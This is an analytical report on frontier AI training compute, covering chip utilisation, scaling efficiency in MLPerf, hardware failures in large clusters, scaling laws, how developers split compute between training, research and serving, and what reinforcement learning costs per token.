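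None of this loss appears in utilisation, which measures arithmetic rather than learning. A result from the server maker HPE gives an idea of how large the loss can be. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) reports that a benchmark version of Llama 3.1 405B took 475 minutes to reach its target on a single rack of GB300s. On the same hardware, it took 158 minutes with fewer warm-up steps (the early steps in which the learning rate rises), and 50 minutes with a smaller batch as well.

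### Utilisation needs a stated denominator

The best published pretraining speed for a GB200-class chip is 1,648 TFLOP/s, which NVIDIA reached with DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. That is 66% of the chip's BF16 peak or 33% of its FP8 peak. NVIDIA did not state the precision in its announcement.

NVIDIA says its MLPerf 6.0 entries for the same model used MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of values share a scaling factor, even for attention, which had usually been calculated in 16 bits. If the record run used a similar recipe, most of its arithmetic was in 8 bits, and 33% is the right utilisation figure. The 66% figure would then compare 8-bit work with a 16-bit peak. On that basis, a chip running at 60% of its FP8 peak would show a utilisation of 120%.

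The table gives both percentages for several runs.

| Run | FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s (BF16) | 4.0e14 | 41% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, original run (largely FP8) | 3.4e14 | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, earlier NVIDIA result | 6.1e14 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s, JAX software | 1.0e15 | 41% | 21% |
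| DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s, Megatron Core software | 1.6e15 | 66% | 33% |

Software accounts for a good part of the rise from 606 to 1,648 TFLOP/s, which NVIDIA presents as a gain of one chip generation. GB200 and GB300 chips have about the same peak speed in BF16 and FP8, so a faster peak can't explain the rise. On the same GB300 rack, NVIDIA's own software became 1.5 times as fast in six months, and the JAX version became nearly ten times as fast.

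The base case assumes that each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster runs at 8.75e14 FLOP/s, a little over half the record speed. At the record speed, the cluster would deliver 1.3e27 FLOP in 90 days instead of 6.8e26. A real run is unlikely to reach that total, because NVIDIA measured the record on fewer than four racks, with software it had tuned for this one model. Going from 256 to 1,024 chips reduced the speed per chip by only 1.5%, but 100,000 chips is about a hundred times more than 1,024.

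### How well training scales up to 10,000 chips

*Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, defines the training benchmark as the time a system takes to train a model to a target quality. Slower chips and wasted tokens both increase that time. The suite has included a DeepSeek-V3 test since 2026, and companies have entered clusters of very different sizes. If four times as many chips finish four times as fast, the scaling efficiency is 100%. CoreWeave's GB300s took 5.54 minutes with 2,048 chips and 2.02 minutes with 8,192, which is a speed-up of 2.74 times and an efficiency of 69%.

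| Round and chip | Smaller entry | Larger entry | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, GB200 | 2,048 chips, 7.84 min | 8,192 chips, 3.34 min | 59% |
| 6.0, GB300 | 2,048 chips, 5.54 min | 8,192 chips, 2.02 min | 69% |
| 6.1, TPU v7 | 2,048 chips, 5.03 min | 8,192 chips, 1.70 min | 74% |
| 6.1, Rubin | 256 chips, 16.12 min | 1,024 chips, 4.14 min | 97% |
| 6.1, GB300 | 1,024 chips, 8.03 min | 8,192 chips, 1.53 min | 66% |
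| 6.1, GB300 | 1,024 chips, 8.03 min | 10,240 chips, 1.38 min | 58% |

The GB200 times come from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, which labels them as seconds, although its GB300 figures match those CoreWeave gives in minutes. The smaller TPU entries are in IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, and Google confirms the largest. For round 6.1, NVIDIA (2026) gives the time for 1,024 GB300s, and Hardwareluxx gives the times for the larger GB300 clusters and for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) reports that 10,240 chips was the largest scale of the round and that Microsoft's Azure matched it with GB200 systems.

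Companies tend to advertise the smaller steps. NVIDIA highlights Rubin's 97% up to 1,024 chips, and Google highlights 96% for its TPUs up to 4,096. But from 4,096 to 8,192 chips, both the TPUs and CoreWeave's GB300s kept only 77%. The two systems use different chips, networks and software, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the benchmark itself. The job stays the same size however many chips share it, so at 8,192 chips each has little to do.

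A developer with a larger cluster would normally train a larger model, so these results probably exaggerate the loss in a real run. Llama 3 is a better guide in this respect. Meta reported 430 TFLOP/s per chip on 8,192 H100s and 400 on 16,384, so each chip kept 93% of its speed when the cluster doubled. Meta attributed the drop to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, which left each copy of the model with half as many sequences to work on.

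If each doubling beyond 100,000 chips kept 93% of the compute delivered per chip, 300,000 chips would deliver 2.7 times the compute of 100,000. At 77% per doubling, they would deliver only twice as much. Both figures are extrapolations from far smaller clusters, but they give a rough range.

### Failures over a run of months

An MLPerf entry covers only a small fraction of a real training run. Even if the 1,024 GB300s ran at NVIDIA's record speed for all 8.03 minutes, they did only about 8e20 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. MLPerf runs are also too short to measure reliability, because a cluster that works for two minutes may still fail many times a day.

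Meta published the most useful record of such failures. During 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining on up to 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance and similar reasons, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs. In synchronous training, every chip has to finish a step before the next can begin, so a single failure can stop the whole job. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and loses the work done since then.

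The count works out to one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. At the same rate per chip-hour, the 83-second benchmark run on 10,240 chips had about a 0.5% chance of stopping unexpectedly. The chance is much higher for longer runs.

| Cluster at Llama 3's failure rate | Time between unexpected stops | Unexpected stops in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 chips | 3.1 hours | about 700 |
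| 100,000 chips | 30 minutes | about 4,300 |
| 300,000 chips | 10 minutes | about 13,000 |

Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes to an average stop. At 17 minutes per stop, a 100,000-chip cluster would lose more than half of its time, and the 300,000-chip cluster would make almost no progress. Any developer that trains one model on this many chips must therefore have fewer failures per chip, restart much faster, or be able to drop a faulty group of chips and carry on with the rest.

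Developers with clusters of 100,000 chips or more do not appear to have published a comparable log, so outsiders can't tell how far they have succeeded. The chips are also different. A GB200 rack has many more interdependent parts than an H100 server, so a failure rate from 2024 may be too high or too low for it.

Some failures impair training without stopping the job. According to the post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, GPT-4's training was slow at first because its chips added up gradients in a 16-bit format. Once such a sum is large enough, adding a small number leaves it unchanged after rounding, so many small gradients were lost. The story is second-hand, but the rounding problem is real and gets worse as a sum has more terms. The post's source expected new problems of this kind to appear at each larger scale. A developer who finds one after a month may have to throw away that month's compute,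 even though utilisation looked fine throughout.

### Latency and training at several sites

Training also has a limit that more chips can't remove, because a model has to process its layers in order and each layer takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Epoch AI calls this limit on training compute the latency wall. It estimates that starting a multiplication on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, takes 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results within an 8-chip server takes another 9.2. Each training step goes through a layer's four multiplications in sequence, forwards and backwards, so the minimum is 8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds per layer and step. When chips in different servers share a layer, the minimum rises to 290–440 microseconds.

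Every layer of every step adds at least this much time to the run. Larger models have more layers and need more tokens, and the critical batch size limits how far the developer can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches. Epoch AI concluded that a run of up to nine months could not exceed 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP without better networks or larger batches. The 300,000-chip base case uses 2.0e27 FLOP, less than a thousandth of even the lower limit. At 400 microseconds per layer, a model with Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers would need at least 0.05 seconds per step, which is short compared with steps of several seconds.

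Training one model at several sites is a more practical concern, because a developer may find it easier to get power for three sites of 100,000 chips than for one of 300,000. Data parallelism suits this arrangement because each site can hold complete copies of the model and only has to exchange gradients with the others once per step. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

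Distance between data centres limits training less than one might expect. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000 km fibre loop connecting the main US data centres. Each update would require two trips around the loop, taking 110 milliseconds in total, so a 300-day run could make 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch and a model sized to match the total data, the run could use about 6e31 FLOP.

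Bandwidth is the tighter constraint. Llama 3.1 405B has 1.6 terabytes of gradients at four bytes per parameter. To send them between two sites in one second of each six-second step, Meta would have needed about 13 terabits per second, roughly what a single optical fibre can carry. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model for 300,000 chips would have about 4.1 trillion parameters, and its steps would be shorter, at about 3.2 seconds. Sending its gradients in the same share of each step would require about 250 terabits per second, or a quarter of that with 8-bit gradients.

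Overland cables contain hundreds of fibres, so even the higher figure is technically possible. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030 and considered power a harder problem. But a developer without enough fibre between its sites may have to lay new cable, and permits can take years. Sites close together, such as Google's in Nebraska, have an advantage.

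### What three times the compute buys

A developer can use the larger cluster to finish the same model in a third of the time. If it trains for 90 days either way, scaling laws predict how much better the model will be at predicting text. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 and trained a model called Chinchilla on the basis of their results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

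N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms together are the reducible loss. Compute is 6 × N × D, so the developer has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The best choice is to increase both at about the same rate. With three times the compute, each grows by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three.

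At 20 tokens per parameter, 100,000 chips in the base case can train a dense model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 48 trillion tokens, and 300,000 chips can train one with 4.1 trillion parameters on 82 trillion tokens. The reducible loss falls from about 0.086 to 0.073, or 15%. The total loss falls by less than 1%, from 1.776 to 1.763, because nearly all of it is irreducible. The formula does not predict which abilities a model gains as the reducible loss shrinks.

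These absolute numbers are not very reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and found that the published formula did not fit the data well. They fitted it again and got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and an irreducible loss of 1.82. With these values, parameters and tokens still grow about 1.7 times each, but the reducible loss falls by 18% instead of 15%.

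Meta found in its Llama 3 experiments that the optimal number of tokens grows slightly faster with compute than the optimal number of parameters. Three times the compute calls for about 1.8 times the tokens and 1.7 times the parameters. At 3.8e25 FLOP, Meta's fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. So the best ratio depends on the data and the training method, while the advice to increase parameters and tokens together has held up better.

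Mixture-of-experts models have moved further from the old ratio. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Developers also have a reason to train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla formula recommends, because it is cheaper to run. Either choice increases the demand for data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with large uncertainty, that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and much of that text is of poor quality. A developer who triples its compute may therefore have to repeat data or generate more, while the formula assumes fresh text throughout.

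Compute lost in the cluster affects the final model less than it affects the compute total. If 300,000 chips deliver 2.7 times the compute of 100,000, the 2022 fit predicts a 14% fall in reducible loss, compared with 15% for a full tripling. If they deliver only twice as much, it predicts 10%, about two thirds of the improvement expected from a full tripling.

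## How much of a developer's compute goes into one model?

The calculations so far are for a whole cluster training one model for 90 days. But developers also need their chips to answer customers' requests, run experiments and generate training data. The size of a cluster therefore limits how much compute a training run can use, but the run may use much less.

OpenAI could not have come close to that ceiling in early 2025. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the time. A pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half of the fleet for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, running finished models already took 44% of OpenAI's compute, and experiments needed some of the rest. In the base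 case, which assumes 35% utilisation in BF16, a run of that size takes even more GPUs, about 370,000 H100s for 90 days.

### How much compute the developers have

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers had for all purposes at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
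|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 1.9 GW of data centre power, which OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, and the New Carlisle site |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Colossus 1 and 2, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | probably a little under half of Google's 4–5 million | Google's chips, less those for cloud customers and other products |
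| Meta Superintelligence Labs | part of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta's chips, less those that rank posts and advertisements |

OpenAI's total is the best supported. The company disclosed power capacity of 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from those figures by assuming a mix of Nvidia generations. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 implies a similar total. The totals exclude chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about a quarter to OpenAI's or Anthropic's figure.

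In a 90-day run, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would deliver 4.6e27 FLOP. The training run for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have been far smaller. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GPUs at Abilene over 90 to 120 days. Those GPUs count as 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Since the run lasted at most a third of a year, it would have used less than 5% of a year's compute even if OpenAI had added no chips in 2026.

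Infobae estimates the cost of Astra's final run at $500 million to $1 billion, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the run would account for 1–2% of that year's spending.

### Final runs and the rest of research

Serving customers accounts for part of the gap, but final training runs are also a small part of the research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their costs.

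| Developer | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The remainder went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that so much work comes before a large run because a developer wants to know that a method works before committing months of compute to it.

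The two Chinese figures combine a published total with an estimated part. The research spending comes from the companies' listing documents. For the final runs, Denain and Wu took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and turned it into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model some months before it comes out. For most models, they assumed the 16-bit peak speed of the H800 (a version of the H100 with slower links), 15–35% utilisation during pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Under these assumptions, 1e24 FLOP of pretraining costs $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to include this uncertainty in the result.

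MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video model. The company published so little about the model that Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That is a lower limit, because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high, because its published spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

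Utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain. It is lower than in pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in the body of their article but 1–10% in the appendix, and halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage.

The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports of the company's finances. According to those reports, OpenAI's 2024 costs included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion as that year's share of research hardware costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion of hardware, for a total of $5 billion. If the period was four years, the hardware comes to $4 billion and the total to $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs drops to about 7%.

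All three percentages are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long final run does, as jobs fail or researchers need time to look at results. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17% of the FLOP.

A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some of these experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others or train on the output of their models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and the error ranges are too wide to test it with only three companies.

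### Research and serving in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic also disclosed its accounts when it filed for a stock market listing. It most recently updated the filing on November 17, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used an earlier version to work out how the company divides its compute.

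| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic does not separate training from research, and the last row also includes inference from Anthropic's own staff using Claude. If final runs took the same 10–23% of this category as at the three companies above, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 6–15% of its total compute bill. Nothing in the published accounts confirms that the 10–23% range applies to Anthropic.

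Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $9.9 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares that quarter with all of 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million, and estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, because prices vary. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of third-quarter capacity came through short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as much more expensive than its long contracts.

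### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A single run takes a small part of a developer's compute, but the largest runs have grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4.1 to 5.6). Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and most of the remaining growth comes from faster hardware.

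For the 19 models for which Epoch AI has estimates of both compute and duration, the cluster's training speed grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4-fold annual growth in duration gives 4.5, close to the observed 4.8-fold growth in compute. But Epoch AI also says that the computing power used for frontier training grows about 2.4 times a year, which would give only 3.4. Better utilisation, lower precision or differences between the samples would have to explain the gap.

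Unlike either rate, a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra separates the number of chips from the speed of each chip, if the reported figures for both models are correct. According to a leak cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The speed per chip used below for Astra is the base case's assumption.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
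| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 times |
| FLOP/s per chip | 9.7e13 | 8.75e14 | 9 times |
| Length of run | 95 days | 90 days | 0.95 times |
| Training compute | 2e25 FLOP | 6.8e26 FLOP | 34 times |

More than half of the growth came from faster chips. Run length contributed nothing, because GPT-4's training run was already long for its time. Even if Astra's run lasted 120 days, that would increase its compute by only a quarter.

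If the recent trend continued, frontier training runs would last a full year in about 2029. Epoch AI doubts that they will become much longer under current conditions, because a long run commits the developer to ageing chips and methods. For example, if the clusters available to a developer become 3.2 times as fast each year and the model must be ready in two years, a two-year run starting today delivers 24 months of compute at today's speed. Waiting a year and then training for 12 months on the newer cluster delivers the equivalent of 38 months.

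More generally, if the available speed grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that has to end on a fixed date delivers compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest at L = 1/g. Growth of 3.2 times a year means g = 1.16, so the best length is about ten months. Better algorithms shorten it further. If each FLOP also becomes twice as useful every year, g rises to 1.86 and the best length is six and a half months. Epoch AI's own, more detailed analysis gave six months as the limit under its most aggressive assumptions. Competition pushes in the same direction, since a rival can release two models while the developer waits for one. Slower progress in chips and algorithms would favour longer runs.

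If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow only as fast as the hardware. At Epoch AI's higher rate, that means 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8. Developers could make up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for their largest runs, but that also has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total.

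### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold from each whole-numbered GPT model to the next, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at 1e27 FLOP or more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published either total, but Epoch AI considers it very likely.

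Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and a model trained with the new methods could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

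This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute. The company could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute was just as large, but Epoch AI says either plan would have taken too long. Post-training needs suitable tasks and data, which take time to build, and many trial runs to find settings that work. Each run takes more compute with a large model.

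OpenAI was also under pressure to release something. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a small model to imitate it.

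The comparison covers final runs only. OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. An outsider who looked only at released models would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

### What is known about GPT-6

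Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon match pretraining compute, and further growth would then add substantially to the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good data or training tasks might prevent this.

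The forecast was probably right, although the evidence is thin. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* also reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. GPT-4.5's total compute is uncertain, but Epoch AI's article suggests a cost between $200 million and $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, that buys 1.2e26 to 3.1e26 FLOP. In the base case, a cluster of 100,000 GB200-class chips would deliver that much compute in 16 to 41 days. Astra's run reportedly lasted at least 90 days.

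This conclusion depends on the length of the run, for which Infobae gives no source, and on the figure of 100,000 chips, which may be the peak number in use. Reinforcement learning could also weaken it by lowering utilisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* names reinforcement learning alongside pretraining as one of the "big bets" behind the model. If the whole run had averaged 10% utilisation, in the range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, 90 days would have delivered only 1.9e26 FLOP, which may be less than GPT-4.5 used. But part of the run must have been pretraining, at a higher utilisation, and 8-bit arithmetic would raise the total.

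In 2025, Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. At 35% utilisation, 90 to 120 days of training would give Astra between 6.8e26 and 9.1e26 FLOP across all stages, which is consistent with his forecast unless OpenAI got much more compute from each chip. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, expects the next model to use 400,000 GPUs, which would deliver 2.7e27 FLOP in 90 days. He has given no date, and he has a commercial interest in the forecast because Nvidia sells the chips.

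### What a developer can do with three times the chips

A developer that goes from 100,000 to 300,000 chips can train one larger model. Because larger clusters are less efficient, it gets 2 to 2.7 times the compute of the smaller cluster in the same 90 days. A mistake in the training method also wastes three times as much chip time.

It can also train the same model sooner, in 33 to 45 days instead of 90, which would be valuable to a company in OpenAI's position in 2025. The total FLOP would stay the same, so a record of training compute would show no growth.

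The third use is research. If 100,000 chips train the next model, the other 200,000 can complete twenty trial runs in the same 90 days, each with a tenth of the final run's compute. Trial runs don't need all the chips in one place, so the developer avoids most of the losses of a very large cluster. OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025 fits this pattern better than it fits a single large run.

The last option, serving more customers, has become much more attractive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, compared with $1.10 a year earlier. At $3 per chip-hour, 200,000 chips cost $1.3 billion for 90 days. At Anthropic's average return, they would bring in almost $9 billion. Additional customers may pay less than the average, but Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, so a larger training run means turning some customers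 away.

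## How does reinforcement learning use compute?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model has to generate its own text before it can learn from it. Much of the work is therefore similar to generating responses for users, and chip utilisation is low. As a result, RL can take a modest share of a model's training FLOP but a much larger share of its chip-hours.

### One step of RL

An RL run repeats the same cycle thousands of times. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes in unusual detail how this works in a production run. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active), and trained it further on coding tasks.

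Each step begins by sampling tasks. Cursor never trains on the same task twice and favours harder tasks later in the run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) sample 48 maths problems per step from a set of about 53,000 and go through the set several times.

The model then makes several attempts at each task. Khatri and colleagues use 16, which gives 768 rollouts per step. Each of these is a single answer of up to about 14,000 tokens. In Cursor's run, a rollout is a whole working session. Fireworks AI ran the chips that generated Cursor's rollouts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, who works there, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a session might take 50 turns, in which the model writes code, calls tools and reads what they return.

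Every rollout gets a score. A program can check whether code compiles or passes its tests, and a second model can grade things like style against written criteria. What matters for the update is how a rollout did compared with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = score of the rollout − average score of its group.

If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a group of 16 rollouts with 4 passes has an average score of 0.25. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes the choices in the four passing rollouts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

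At the end of the step, the training chips send the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts.

### What a token costs

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes 6, as in pretraining. With N active parameters and T tokens in all rollouts together,

RL compute ≈ 8 × N × T.

Text that a tool returns counts towards T, because the model has to read it. Attention again adds to the total compute when contexts are long. Composer 2's context window holds 200,000 tokens, but the model learned to summarise its own work and carry on, which let Cursor train it on rollouts of millions of tokens.

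Some methods also run each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model and penalise the new one for moving too far from it. Running the frozen copy adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Khatri and colleagues leave this step out, as do other large runs. A grading model adds 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads, so a grader as large as the model itself would raise the total from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token. Test scripts run on ordinary processors and aren't included in the count.

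Developers also throw some rollouts away. Khatri and colleagues filter out groups in which every attempt got the same score. Others drop rollouts that hit the length limit, although Cursor saw no benefit from this in small trials and keeps them. A rejected rollout costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token to generate but, if the developer drops it early enough, nothing to train on. If a developer keeps a share k of the rollouts and generates replacements for the rest, the cost becomes

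6 + 2 / k FLOP per parameter for each token kept.

If the developer rejects half of the generated text, the arithmetic required rises by only a quarter, from 8 to 10 FLOP, but the chips have to generate twice as much text.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 37 billion active parameters for 3.3e24 FLOP, as DeepSeek did with V3, and then trains it for 10,000 RL steps. Each step uses 512 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and rollouts average 20,000 tokens. These RL figures are invented, though 10,000 steps is not far from the 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run.

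10,000 × 512 × 16 × 20,000 ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

8 × 37 billion × 1.6 trillion ≈ 4.9e23 FLOP

The RL ratio in FLOP is therefore 15%. If pretraining ran at 30% utilisation and RL at 10%, each FLOP of RL took three times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, and the ratio in chip-hours is 44%. On GB200-class chips, this comes to about 1.2 million chip-hours for pretraining and 540,000 for RL. The ratio in dollars would also be about 44% if every chip-hour cost the same. A published RL ratio is hard to interpret unless the developer states whether it measures FLOP, chip-hours or dollars.

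### Why generation uses chips poorly

In a rollout, a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory for each token. Each BF16 parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used for 2 FLOP per token, so a single rollout needs only 1 FLOP for each byte read. A GB300 can read about 8 terabytes and do 2.5e15 FLOP per second, or about 310 FLOP per byte, so it would need to work on about 310 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Pretraining avoids this problem because thousands of tokens go through the model together and share each read.

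Mixture-of-experts models need to generate far more rollouts at once. Kimi K2.5 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so each expert processes only one rollout in 48 at any moment. A copy of the model would have to generate about 15,000 rollouts at once to give every expert enough work, and a step in the example has only 8,192. Each rollout also needs a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. The chip has to read this cache for every new token too, and rollouts can't share it.

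Large scale-up domains make rollouts faster. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K2.5 take up about a terabyte. In a server of eight chips, each chip holds 130 gigabytes of weights and takes 16 milliseconds to read them. In an NVL72 rack, each of the 72 chips holds 14 gigabytes and takes 1.8 milliseconds. If every token requires one full read of the weights, a rollout of 20,000 tokens takes at least 5.4 minutes on the server and 36 seconds on the rack. Drafting several tokens at a time can make rollouts faster than this, while traffic between chips and KV-cache reads make them slower. A rack also stores only one copy of the model, while nine servers with the same number of chips store nine. This leaves the rack about 70% more memory for KV caches, and each read of an expert can serve the rollouts of all 72 chips.

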